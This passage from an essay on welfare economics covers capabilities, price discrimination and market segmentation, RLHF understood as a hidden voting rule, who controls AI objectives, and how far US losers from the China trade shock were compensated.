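The two men could strike a deal, but a system that maximizes a welfare total would impose it without asking either of them. For the same reason, a pricing program that could raise total surplus by reading its customers' private messages would count the intrusion as a loss only to the extent that customers judged themselves worse off, which might be not at all if they never found out.

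Sen's second complaint is that welfare totals leave out what people can do and be, which he called their capabilities. In his 1998 Nobel lecture, published as *Poverty analysis should go beyond income level*, he applied the point to measures of poverty. Someone who needs a wheelchair may have an income above the poverty line and still be unable to get to work. People who have long been deprived may also learn to want little, and so would pay little for things that would change their lives.

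The three buyers at the bottom of the ten-buyer market illustrate this, since perfect price discrimination gets them the good but leaves their surplus at zero. If the good is an internet connection, they can now apply for jobs and talk to a doctor online. A measure of capabilities includes that gain, which no weighting of surplus can do because zero surplus is still zero under any weight.

But each of the three also has a dollar less, and if they would have spent it on food, their capabilities may have shrunk in another way. Someone has to judge whether the connection is worth more than the meal, and they need some confidence to override the buyers' own view that the two are about equal. The capability approach seems most useful for goods such as schooling, healthcare and communication, where low willingness to pay is a poor guide to what the good would do for a person.

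### The voting rule inside preference training

Developers of chatbots already combine many people's preferences into one score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Software then gives each answer y a score r(y), and sets the scores so that the formula

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

matches people's choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers with high scores. The formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, treats people who disagree as if they were one person who keeps wavering.

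*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains what happens when the disagreement is real. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate against the answers it might face equals its actual average. A higher score means a higher predicted average, so with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the scores rank answers by their average win rate. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the same rule for elections in the 18th century.

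Suppose 60 people out of 100 rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most people think A is best. If the developer had left out C, which everyone thinks is worse than B, A would have won by 60 to 40. Whether A or B wins therefore depends on an answer that is nobody's first choice, which breaks Arrow's last condition. Chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the number of paraphrases in the data can also affect the result. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, but it requires a definition of "close".

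Developers often record only the majority's choice for each pair because they regard the minority's choices as noise. In the example, A would then win two contests, B one and C none, so A would get the highest score. What looks like data cleaning would therefore determine whether the top score goes to A, the favorite of 60 people, or B, which nobody ranks last. B may well be the better answer, but hardly anyone involved would realize that they had chosen between the two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the training formula as a "hidden ballot box".

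In practice, a single function has to score every answer, and it can't fit every comparison. It may then rank one answer above another even though everybody prefers the second, which Borda's rule never does. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) mentions a remedy that adapts a rule from voting theory to this setting.

### What the comparisons miss

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how far training on comparisons can fall short of maximizing users' average utility. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible groups of users. A method with a distortion of 1 would maximize average utility for every group.

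In their model, each answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each user. Users' choices are partly random, but the larger the difference in utility between two answers, the more likely they are to pick the better one. A parameter β sets how strongly that difference affects the choice. At β = 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 to them over an answer worth 0 in 99 percent of cases, but picks an answer worth 0.1 over one worth 0 in only 62 percent.

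Suppose one user in five gets a utility of 1 from a special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining four get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The special answer then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. Nothing in the data distinguishes it, yet its average utility is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08. With one comparison per user, no method can find it except by luck. If there are many answers, the distortion of any method is at least

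(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. For the three members of the cooperative, that would mean choosing each pricing rule a third of the time. RLHF's worst case is higher, at least about β when β is large. When developers keep the trained model close to the original one, as they usually do, RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with β, while the limit for Nash learning stays the same. If most of the comparisons involve an answer that the restricted model can rarely give, the scores of the answers it can give mainly reflect how they did against that one, and may be in the wrong order.

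Gölz and colleagues prove bounds on what could happen, and don't measure how badly any actual chatbot serves its users. Their benchmark also matters for the fourth position, because average utility on a common scale from 0 to 1 is itself a welfare total and assumes that one user's 1 is worth the same as another's. A critic who rejects all comparisons between people therefore can't say that RLHF has high distortion. Distortion is a strong objection to leaving the aggregation rule to chance, but it gives no reason to avoid totals.

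Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, reduce the problem by giving different answers to different users. Their method achieves the same limit on distortion for every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. This works for advice on coffee but not for a tax schedule or a uniform price, which everyone has to share.

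### Whose preferences count

The outcome of even a good voting rule depends on who votes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on the pooled choices of unrepresentative contractors doesn't follow society's preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version of this point for a model that picks between options with the probabilities it learned. The result assumes that people's utilities depend linearly on a fixed set of features and that the training questions resemble the ones the model will face. Under these assumptions, RLHF has the same effect on everyone's welfare as picking a random labeler for each question and doing what that person would do, so someone who labels twice as often gets twice the influence.

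If a rule follows the preferences of one person chosen at random, nobody gains by misreporting their own. But when a few people care intensely and the rest care slightly the other way, the majority's mild preference usually wins. In the worst case, almost all of the possible welfare is lost. Wojtowicz and colleagues found no case that extreme in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

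*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies an earlier stage, estimating what people prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so developers increasingly have AI models predict what people with a given profile would prefer, and these predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. Ding and colleagues prove that allocating a limited budget of human judgments to maximize average accuracy can leave one group with arbitrarily low accuracy, even if the same budget could have represented that group perfectly and still met the other group's needs.

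Their solution is to give each person a weight, add more for people whom the guesses represent badly, and ask for the human judgments that raise the weighted total most. In tests with simulated people, they doubled the weight of a chosen tenth of the population and obtained human labels for 20 percent of comparisons. This recovered 75 to 86 percent of the average benefit of labeling everything correctly. The choice of whom to ask can therefore introduce distributional weights into a system before training starts.

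### Voting rules, deliberation and rights

One proposal is to choose the voting rule openly, for properties that people can understand and debate. Nash learning, for example, always picks an answer that beats every other answer in a majority vote, if there is one, and is unaffected by exact copies of an answer. Researchers have also had people vote on rules that an AI system designed. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) looks at "constitutions", the written principles that some developers train their models to follow. In practice a company's board may well decide what goes into them. Collective constitutional AI takes suggestions from the public instead, but it has no formal guarantees. The paper recommends borrowing methods from elections that choose several winners.

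Any such rule can let a majority's slight preference override a minority's strong one. In the example with 60 and 40 people, suppose the 60 get a utility of 1 from A and 0.9 from B, while the 40 get 0 from A and 1 from B. If people always pick the answer they prefer, however slightly, Nash learning always chooses A. The average utility is then 0.60, whereas B would have given 0.94. The guarantee on distortion doesn't apply here, because it assumes that people choose less consistently when their preferences are weak.

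The ten-buyer market has the same problem. If the seller and all ten buyers voted on replacing the uniform price of 2 with perfect discrimination, the seller would vote for it, the three top buyers against it, and the other seven would have no reason to vote. The change would lose by three votes to one, even though the seller would gain twice what the three buyers would lose. A price of zero would beat the uniform price by ten votes to one and leave the seller with nothing.

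Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one evenly split between two passionate camps. Two comparisons per person can, under fairly mild conditions, and a developer could then optimize the product of utilities or almost any other welfare function. This makes it easier to protect minorities, but the developer is again optimizing a single total.

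Deliberation is supposed to change people's preferences before anyone counts them. The political theorists John Dryzek and Christian List argued in 2003 that discussion can help people agree on what a choice is about, even if they still disagree on the answer. That agreement can prevent voting cycles, because majority voting doesn't cycle when the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favorite. In the cooperative, the pricing rules run from least to most personalized, and only Chloe prefers both extremes to the middle option, the discount. If discussion led her to rank it second, it would beat both alternatives. But discussion seems unlikely to resolve a plain conflict of interest, such as how much of the surplus the seller should keep.

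A third approach treats rights as limits that no gain can override. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to train a model to maximize total welfare while keeping each person's welfare above a floor. They tested this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Maximizing the total left some of these people worse off than random choices would have, as did RLHF. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare dropped, mostly because of a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet.

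The same mathematics shows that a floor acts as an additional weight. If wₙ is a person's original weight, the system behaves as if it were maximizing a total with weights wₙ + ηₙ, where ηₙ is zero for anyone above the floor and positive for people the floor protects. Similarly, in the ten-buyer market, a rule against raising anybody's price stops the seller from taking another 3 from the top buyers. Whoever adopts that rule is treating a dollar to those buyers as worth at least as much as a dollar of profit. A constraint may be easier to explain and enforce than a weight, but using one still involves comparing people.

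### Who controls the objective

In *The Means of Prediction* (2025), the economist Maximilian Kasy describes AI systems as machines for maximizing some measurable objective. He argues that the main issue is who chooses that objective, and that the debate about formulas misses this. At present, the people who choose it are those who control the data, computing power, expertise and energy that the systems need. In his view, the important conflict is between these people and everyone else, and the remedy is democratic control by the people the systems affect.

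This applies well to pricing. A retailer that owns its pricing software will not install a welfare function that gives away its profit, however good the argument for it. If a law required such a function, the retailer would still choose the data and estimate everyone's willingness to pay, so a better formula does little for buyers who have no say in these decisions.

The formula still matters, whoever controls the software. A citizens' assembly that took over the retailer's software would have to give it an objective, and the members' preferences might form a cycle like those of Ana, Ben and Chloe. The assembly could also neglect a minority as badly as a company can. Kasy's argument is more convincing as a case for asking who should have control before asking which formula to use. Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a similar point from the technical side, since they can calculate how each choice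 of weights and floors affects people but leave open who should make that choice.

### Building a system without a single total

The designer of a pricing system could first apply limits that the people affected have agreed on, then have the system report several results for each remaining option. In the ten-buyer market, the limits might be that everyone willing to pay more than the cost of supply gets the good, and that nobody pays more than the present price of 2. The first limit rules out the uniform price of 2, and the second rules out perfect discrimination. Three of the remaining options are prices of 1 for the bottom three and 2 for everyone else, a uniform price of 1, and a price of zero.

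| Option | Buyers served | Profit | Consumer surplus | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of 1 and 2 | 10 | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| Uniform price of 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Price of zero | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Total surplus is 20 in every row, so it can't be used to choose between them. A simple vote would produce a price of zero. If the seller could veto anything worse than its present profit of 14, only the prices of 1 and 2 would remain, the same result as a floor under consumer surplus. But a veto protects whoever benefits from the present arrangement. If the seller got its market power by buying up its rivals, there is little reason to think it is entitled to that profit.

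For a chatbot or an advisory system, the developer should record which groups each judgment came from, ask each person for at least two comparisons, and publish the rule that combines them. Rerunning the calculation under a second rule takes little extra work. If Borda's rule and majority voting pick different answers, as they did with 60 and 40 people, there is a real disagreement, and the system could present both answers instead of choosing one without saying so.

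The operator shouldn't be able to change the limits or the voting rule on its own. A seller that can edit the list of limits will drop the price cap as soon as the cap costs it money, so a regulator or a body elected by customers has to control the list and have access to the system's records to check that the system follows it.

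## Does a fairer split reduce total surplus?

In the ten-buyer market, perfect price discrimination produces the largest possible total surplus, 20, but leaves buyers with none of it. Bergemann and colleagues found that buyers can keep part of the same total if someone other than the seller sorts them into groups. In this market, they can keep 6. For a long time before that, perfect price discrimination was the only way economists knew for a monopolist's personalized prices to be fully efficient, so it seemed that buyers had to lose for such a market to work well.

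### The surplus triangle

When a market is segmented, the seller charges each group the price that earns the most from it. Consumer surplus can't be negative, because nobody has to buy. Profit can't fall below what the best uniform price earns, because the seller can always charge everyone that price. Consumer surplus and profit together can't exceed the efficient total.

Bergemann and colleagues proved that these are the only limits. Let u be consumer surplus, π profit, π* the profit from the best uniform price and w* the efficient total. Some segmentation produces any combination that satisfies

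u ≥ 0, π ≥ π*, u + π ≤ w*.

On a graph, these combinations form a triangle. In the ten-buyer market, π* is 14 and w* is 20. One corner is perfect price discrimination, where the seller earns 20 and buyers get nothing. At the worst corner, the seller earns 14 and buyers again get nothing, so 6 of the possible surplus is lost. At the best corner for buyers, the seller earns 14 and buyers keep 6.

Splitting the buyers into two groups reaches the best corner for buyers. The first group has the three bottom buyers, two middle buyers and one top buyer. The seller earns 6 by selling to all six at a price of 1 or to three of them at 2, and only 3 at a price of 3, so it gains nothing by charging more than 1. The second group has the other two middle and two top buyers. They bring in 8 at a price of 2 and 6 at a price of 3, so the seller charges them 2. Everyone buys, and profit is 6 + 8 = 14. In the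 first group, the middle buyers keep 1 each and the top buyer keeps 2. In the second, the two top buyers keep 1 each, which brings the buyers' total to 6.

The buyers willing to pay least give the seller a reason to cut the price for their whole group, which benefits the others in it. Total surplus is 20 both here and under perfect price discrimination, so the two outcomes are equally good if total surplus is the objective.

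The result has a practical weakness, because the seller is indifferent between charging the first group 1 and 2. If it charges 2, the market is back to the uniform price. The designer can fix this by moving the top buyer to the second group. The first group then yields 5 at a price of 1 and only 4 at a price of 2, and the second group still pays 2. With ten buyers, this moves 1 from buyers to the seller, but with thousands of buyers, a very small incentive would be enough to break the tie.

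A harder problem is that two of the four middle buyers pay 1 and the other two pay 2, although all four are willing to pay the same amount. Bergemann and colleagues point out that the designer has to assign such buyers at random, and that buyers would still have reason to hide how much they are willing to pay. Random assignment is unlikely to reassure people who want equal prices because they think buyers should be treated as equals.

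Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found a mistake in a secondary claim of the original paper, about whether one fixed price per group is always enough, but the main result still holds.

### Favoring the middle buyers

Many segmentations reach a total of 20, and they treat the middle and top buyers very differently. The bottom three buyers keep no surplus in any of them because the seller never charges less than 1.

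| Groups and prices | Profit | Surplus of the four middle buyers | Surplus of the three top buyers | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 2 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Each buyer at their own willingness to pay | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 bottom at 1; 4 middle and 3 top at 2 | 17 | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| 3 bottom, 1 middle and 2 top at 1; 3 middle and 1 top at 2 | 14 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 bottom, 2 middle and 1 top at 1; 2 middle and 2 top at 2 | 14 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
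| 3 bottom and 3 middle at 1; 1 middle and 2 top at 2; 1 top at 3 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 20 |

Augias and colleagues use this same market to ask how a designer should group buyers if surplus matters more when it goes to people who would pay less. They first prove that such a designer never has to give up total surplus. Suppose a grouping leaves someone without the good because the price in their group is too high. The designer can move that person to a group of people who would all pay the same amount. The seller gains a sale, the buyer is no worse off, and the old group's price needn't change because the group lost only someone who wasn't buying.

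At first, favoring the middle buyers doesn't reduce buyers' total surplus either. Between the fourth and fifth rows of the table, a top buyer who pays 1 trades places with a middle buyer who pays 2. This moves a surplus of 1 from the top buyers to the middle ones and leaves profit at 14. But each swap adds a top buyer to the second group, and if that group has too many top buyers, the seller will charge it 3.

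Augias and colleagues treat buyers as shares of a large population, which lets them swap fractions of a buyer between the two groups. The swaps can continue until the first group has 2⅔ middle buyers and ⅓ of a top buyer. The second group then has 1⅓ middle buyers and 2⅔ top buyers, and the seller earns 8 from it at a price of either 2 or 3. The middle buyers now have a surplus of 2⅔ and the top buyers 3⅓, so the total is still 6.

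To help the middle buyers any further, the designer has to put some top buyers in a group of their own, where they pay 3. This is the last row of the table. The first group brings in 6 at a price of 1 or 2, the second brings in 6 at a price of 2 or 3, and the lone top buyer pays 3. Profit rises to 15 and consumer surplus falls to 5. Compared with the best split that leaves profit at 14, the middle buyers gain ⅓ and the top buyers lose 1⅓. The change is therefore worthwhile only if a dollar to a middle buyer counts more than 4 times as much as a dollar to a top buyer. (With ten whole buyers, the comparison is between the last two rows. The middle buyers gain 1 and the top buyers lose 2, so the threshold is 2.)

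With the income weights and an inequality aversion of 1.4, a ratio of 4 means that the top buyers earn about 2.7 times as much as the middle ones. But this threshold applies only if profit has no weight. If a dollar of profit counts as much as a dollar to a top buyer, the seller's gain of 1 offsets most of the top buyers' loss, and any extra weight on the middle buyers justifies the change. So someone who wants to maximize consumer surplus and someone who wants to help poorer buyers can disagree about the last row, even though total surplus is 20 either way.

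A regulator could enforce such a segmentation without seeing anybody's personal data. According to Augias and colleagues, it only needs to observe how many people face each price. Suppose it requires the seller to charge six people 1 and four people 2. If everyone buys, the seller earns 14, and no other way of assigning those prices can earn more. But the fourth and fifth rows have the same number of people at each price and the same profit. The seller has no reason to prefer one to the other, so the regulator can't guarantee that the middle buyers get the larger benefit by controlling price counts alone.

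### More than one seller

*On the Alignment of Consumer Surplus and Total Surplus* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2025) extends the result to sellers who compete on price. Suppose a rival offers a similar product, neither seller has any costs, and each of the ten buyers would pay 1, 2 or 3 more for the first seller's version. Even if the rival charges nothing, the first seller can earn 14 by charging 2, just as the monopolist did. If the buyers are divided into the same groups as before, the first seller still earns only 14, and everyone gets the version they prefer. Buyers keep the other 6, plus everything the rival's version would have been worth to them.

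In general, each seller is guaranteed at least what it would earn if its rivals sold at cost. Bergemann and colleagues prove that there is a way to inform sellers that limits each of them to that amount while still giving each buyer the product that creates the most surplus. The proof assumes that buyers know what each product is worth to them, that sellers know their own costs, and that nobody sells below cost.

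The result can fail when buyers are unsure which product suits them. Suppose two sellers offer different headphones that cost nothing to make. Every buyer would get a value of 10 from one pair and 6 from the other, and each pair suits half of the buyers better. If buyers and sellers know who prefers what, the preferred seller charges 4, the other charges nothing, and the buyer keeps 6 out of a total of 10. If buyers don't know which pair suits them, they expect to get 8 from either. Competition then drives both prices to zero, and buyers keep all 8. They gain 2 on average by knowing less, but the total falls by 2 because half of them end up with the wrong pair.

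Bergemann and colleagues find the same conflict in a standard model of two sellers at opposite ends of a line, where buyers generally do best with imprecise information about which product they prefer. A shopping agent built to maximize the surplus of its many users could therefore have a reason to tell them less.

Auctions are another case where a more even split need not reduce total surplus. When several identical items are for sale, the seller can charge all winners the same price or make each pay their own bid. Under standard assumptions, both methods give the items to the same people and raise the same revenue on average, but they divide the surplus among winners differently. *Equitable Auctions* (Finster, Loiseau and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single price splits the surplus most evenly when the item is worth the same to everybody. When its value is purely personal, having winners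 pay their own bids is often more even, because winners who value the item more pay more. The paper also constructs a payment rule that gives every winner the same surplus without reducing expected revenue.

### Limits on what the designer knows

Mixing buyers in the right proportions requires detailed data and the freedom to use it. If a platform can only give the seller all of its data or none, a fairer split reduces total surplus by 3 in the ten-buyer market. Total surplus is 20 when the platform shares everything, and buyers get none of it. When the platform shares nothing, total surplus is 17 and buyers get 3.

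Even a seller with excellent data can't predict exactly what each person would pay. In *Good Data and Bad Data*, Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh (2025) model this uncertainty by giving each type of consumer a demand curve instead of one known willingness to pay. They ask when more data always raises, or always lowers, a weighted sum of consumer surplus and profit.

Suppose that at a price of p, one town buys 8 − p units and another buys 12 − p, and supply costs nothing. The most profitable uniform price is 5, which yields a profit of 50 and consumer surplus of 29, for a total of 79. If the seller has data that tells the towns apart, it charges 4 in the first and 6 in the second. Profit rises to 52, consumer surplus falls to 26 and the total falls to 78. The seller still sells ten units, but some now go to people who value them less. Withholding the data therefore leaves both consumer surplus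 and total surplus higher.

If the first town buys only 4 − p units, the answer reverses. The seller's best uniform price is now 6, at which the first town buys nothing. A seller who can tell the towns apart still charges 6 in the second but charges 2 in the first, so both the seller and the first town gain. Farboodi and colleagues find that data has a consistent effect only if the groups' demand curves aren't too far apart and meet further conditions. For some demand curves, more data raises total surplus but lowers consumer surplus, so a platform has to choose between them.

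The designer may also be unsure of the seller's costs. *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that two corners of the triangle can then be unattainable, including the best one for buyers. Suppose that in the ten-buyer market a unit costs nothing three times out of four and 0.50 the rest of the time, and only the seller knows which. At a cost of zero, the seller earns the same from the group of three bottom, two middle and one top buyer whether it charges 1 or 2. At a cost of 0.50, it earns 3 by charging 1 and 4.50 by charging 2, so it charges 2 and the bottom three don't buy.

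A safer grouping puts only one middle buyer with the bottom three. The seller then serves everyone at either cost, but buyers keep only 4. The riskier grouping gives buyers 6 when the cost is zero. In the quarter of cases when it isn't, buyers get 3, and three sales worth 0.50 each are lost. On average, buyers get 5.25, which is 1.25 more than under the safer grouping, while total surplus is about 0.38 lower. Deng and colleagues can't describe every possible outcome with a simple formula, but they give an efficient algorithm that finds the best segmentation for the designer's chosen weights on profit and consumer surplus.

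### Rules against discrimination

Laws can also limit how a seller groups people. US fair-lending law requires lenders to offer the same interest rates to black and white borrowers with the same expected cost of default. Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, study a seller who knows what everyone would pay but must offer the same range of prices, equally often, to two protected groups. They show that the seller in effect pairs each person in one group with someone in the other and charges both the price that earns the most from the pair.

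Suppose the first group has two people who would pay 1 and 2, and both people in the second group would pay 3. The pair who would pay 2 and 3 bring in 4 at a price of 2 and 3 at a price of 3, so the seller charges 2, both buy, and the person who would pay 3 gets a surplus of 1. The pair who would pay 1 and 3 bring in 2 at a price of 1 and 3 at a price of 3, so the seller charges 3 and the other person goes without. Without the rule, the seller would have sold to all four and kept the entire surplus of 9. With it, total surplus is 8, and the only buyer who gets any is in the group willing to pay more.

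Strack and Yang find that either group can gain from such a rule, but some people with a low willingness to pay always lose access. A stricter version, which also requires both groups to buy equally often and at the same prices, helps the group willing to pay more and hurts the other. The group willing to pay more may be richer or have fewer alternatives.

The rule doesn't have to reduce total surplus, because some segmentations that maximize surplus satisfy it. But a seller who chooses the segmentation to maximize profit won't pick one of these. The loss comes from imposing the rule on a seller who still makes every other choice in its own interest.

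### Poor sellers and rich buyers

Sellers are sometimes poorer than buyers. In Iran, the only country with a legal market for kidneys, the government sets a minimum price partly because donors tend to be poor. *Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) studies how to design such markets when nobody can see how much each trader values the good or needs the money. To pay sellers more, the designer has to charge buyers more. Since everyone is free to stay out, some buyers then leave, which reduces total surplus.

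Dworczak and colleagues gave an example in a 2018 version of the paper, restated here in dollars. There are as many buyers as sellers. The most a buyer would pay is spread evenly from $0 to $100. Sellers are poor, so the least a seller would accept is spread evenly from $0 to $25, and a dollar counts four times as much for a seller as for a buyer. At the market price of $20, four fifths of each group trade. The table compares this outcome with two alternatives, in dollars per buyer or seller.

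| Rule | Buyers' surplus | Sellers' surplus | Total surplus | Total with sellers' dollars counted four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price of $20 | 32.00 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 64.00 |
| Minimum price of $25 | 28.13 | 9.38 | 37.50 | 65.63 |
| Buyers pay $50, sellers get $12.50, and all sellers share the difference | 12.50 | 21.88 | 34.38 | 100.00 |

At the minimum price of $25, every seller wants to sell but only three quarters of buyers want to buy, so a lottery decides who sells. This reduces total surplus because fewer trades happen and because some sellers miss out while others who value the good more get to sell it. In this example, a minimum price above the market price is worthwhile only if a seller's dollar counts more than 3 times as much as a buyer's.

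The price gap in the last row works much better. It reduces trade even more, but it collects $18.75 per seller, which the designer pays to every seller whether or not they trade. Some gap is worthwhile if a seller's dollar counts even slightly more than a buyer's. In the example, each dollar that reaches sellers costs buyers about $1.41 on average, compared with $2.82 under the minimum price. If taxes could deliver a dollar to sellers for $1.50, the price gap would be slightly better than taxes, and the minimum price much worse. But paying people who don't trade encourages others to pose as sellers. If the designer can't prevent that, the minimum price is the best remaining option.

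A lottery may also be worthwhile if some sellers are much poorer than others. The sellers willing to accept the least are, on average, those who most need money, and a high price with a lottery gets more money to them. Under Dworczak and colleagues' threshold, a dollar to the poorest sellers the market can identify must count more than twice as much as a dollar to the average seller. The same method rarely works for buyers, because the poorest tend not to buy, so a lower price with a lottery mostly helps better-off people.

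Dworczak and colleagues recommend these methods mainly for when taxes fail, and they don't claim that markets redistribute better than income taxes. Doligalski and colleagues let the government set both and found that the two tools can conflict, because cheaper goods for people with low incomes discourage work, as an income tax does. A government that cares a great deal about the gap between high and low earners should make full use of the income tax and charge everyone the same prices. One that cares less can tax high earners less and offer a subsidy to people with low incomes.

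Another constraint is that people may be able to buy elsewhere. Kang and Watt (2024), in *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution*, study a government that offers a good such as housing alongside a competitive market that sells it at cost. They prove that the government should intervene exactly when a dollar to the poorest buyer counts for more than a dollar of public money. If richer people want better housing, the best program gives the poorest a free basic version, subsidizes those in the middle, and leaves the rich to the private market. If inequality aversion is 1.4 and a public dollar is worth 1.5 times a dollar at the median income, the government should intervene when the poorest buyers earn less than about three quarters of the median.

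### One scheme for many ideas of fairness

A designer may accept that buyers should share the surplus fairly without knowing which welfare function to use. In *Fair Price Discrimination*, Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2023) looked for a single segmentation that does reasonably well under a whole class of these functions. The class includes every welfare function that treats buyers alike, is never negative, and never falls when a buyer gains or when the same total is divided more equally. Both the sum of buyers' surpluses and the surplus of the worst-off buyer qualify.

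The scheme scores at least an eighth of the best possible score on all of these functions at once. It also serves everyone, so it loses no total surplus. Each group contains people with at most two levels of willingness to pay. No scheme can guarantee more than two thirds of the best score in every market, and a scheme that maximizes consumer surplus can't guarantee any fixed fraction.

An eighth is a weak guarantee, so a designer who knows which welfare function to use would do better to maximize it directly. The scheme is more useful as evidence that different ideas of fairness are at least partly compatible.

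A fairer split and a larger total surplus can still conflict. Banerjee and colleagues also require that buyers who value the good more keep, on average, at least as much surplus as buyers who value it less, as happens when everyone pays the same price. The last row of the ten-buyer table breaks this requirement, because the middle buyers keep 0.75 each on average and the top buyers keep 0.67. Leaving the top buyers with less is easier to defend if they value the good more because they are richer than if they value it more because they are sicker.

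### Tie-breaks and trade-offs

When many outcomes reach the largest possible total surplus, a designer can break the tie by having the system pick the one with the highest consumer surplus or the highest weighted surplus. In the ten-buyer market, this replaces perfect price discrimination with one of the splits that give buyers 5 or 6, and total surplus stays the same.

A tie-break is enough when the system has good estimates of costs and of what people would pay, can mix buyers freely, and doesn't drive anyone out of the market. The seller must also be unable to regroup buyers for itself. If the system sets prices directly, it can give buyers more than 6, as the equal split does, but a seller who is free to leave may then leave.

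Real estimates are noisy, so exact ties will be rare, and the designer has to say how close counts as a tie. In the ten-buyer market, a tolerance of 1 percent means accepting a loss of up to 0.20 in total surplus for a fairer result, which is already a small trade-off.

The designer can check whether a fairer split reduces total surplus by running the system twice, once to maximize the total and once to maximize the fairer objective, and comparing the totals. If the totals match, the tie-break is enough. Otherwise, the system should report how much each dollar moved to the favored group costs everyone else, as with the $1.41 and $2.82 above, and someone has to decide whether the fairer split is worth that cost.

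## Are the losers compensated afterwards?

People who argue for maximizing total surplus leave redistribution to whoever sets taxes. A policy passes the compensation test if the winners could pay the losers, even if they never do. The double-distortion argument is a reason to redistribute through an income tax rather than by other means, but it doesn't show that the losers are paid. The most closely studied case is US trade with China, which made many goods cheaper for consumers across the country but put workers in competing industries out of work.

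### Earnings and benefits after the China shock

Congress gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization a year later. Imports then put heavy pressure on US makers of textiles and furniture, as Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) recount in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*. In *China Syndrome* (2013), they had compared 722 local labor markets between 1990 and 2007, estimating each area's exposure to Chinese imports from the industries its people worked in. They used Chinese exports to eight other countries to separate the effect of China's growing capacity from changes in what Americans wanted to buy.

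In the average area, Chinese imports rose by $1,140 per worker in the 1990s and by another $1,839 from 2000 to 2007. For every $1,000 of that rise, wages and salaries fell by $549 a year per working-age adult, relative to less exposed areas. Few people moved away, and government transfers rose by only $58 per resident for the same $1,000.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the rise in transfers is per resident, including children and retired people, while the lost earnings are per working-age adult. Autor and colleagues also give the rise in transfers as $113 per worker, and about 70 percent of working-age adults had jobs. Transfers therefore rose by about $79 per working-age adult, or roughly a seventh of the lost earnings.

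Most of that money came from programs that were not designed for people who lose out to trade. Of the $58, medical benefits made up $18, retirement benefits $10 and disability benefits $8. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers who lose their jobs to imports, made up 23 cents.

The one-seventh figure probably understates the help people got, since they also pay less tax when they earn less. If each lost dollar of earnings saved 20 cents in tax, taxes and transfers together would have offset about a third of the loss. The study also can't show what everyone gained from cheaper goods, because it only compares areas with one another.

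Critics dispute how large the losses were. *You Autor Know*, a critique from the US think tank AEI, puts the difference between a very hard-hit area and a little-affected one at 14 manufacturing jobs per 1,000 working-age people, but at only four or five in a less extreme comparison. The size of the losses matters for judging trade policy, but it doesn't change the fraction of them that transfers replaced.

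The losses also lasted. Import competition stopped growing around 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that employment and income per person in the more exposed areas were still lower in 2019. One-off payments or a few months of unemployment benefits could not have made up for that.

### Why voters may not make up the difference

In *Redistribution For Realists*, Liscow (2022) argues that losers are predictably undercompensated because of how people think about policy. Economists imagine a single pool of resources that the government can divide by whatever method wastes least. Liscow thinks voters instead judge each policy area separately, in "policy silos". They may support cheap bus fares for poor people but oppose giving them cash, without treating one as a substitute for the other.

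His main example is the US Department of Transportation, which values an hour of saved travel time at $25 for bus passengers and $63 for air travelers, because air travelers earn more. This favors spending on airports. The standard defense is that a tax on air travelers' extra earnings could leave both groups better off. But if voters won't support that tax, bus passengers get neither the faster journey nor the money.

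Liscow cites three survey experiments:

- People were much more willing to help with rent through a $1,000 tax cut than through a spending program worth the same amount.
- Support for a $2,000 transfer to poor people was 29 percentage points higher when recipients could spend it only on healthcare, food and housing than when they could spend it on anything. The gap was even larger among the richest respondents.
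- People accepted a higher total tax when it came as an income tax plus a payroll tax than when it came as one tax, although the two taxes worked the same way.

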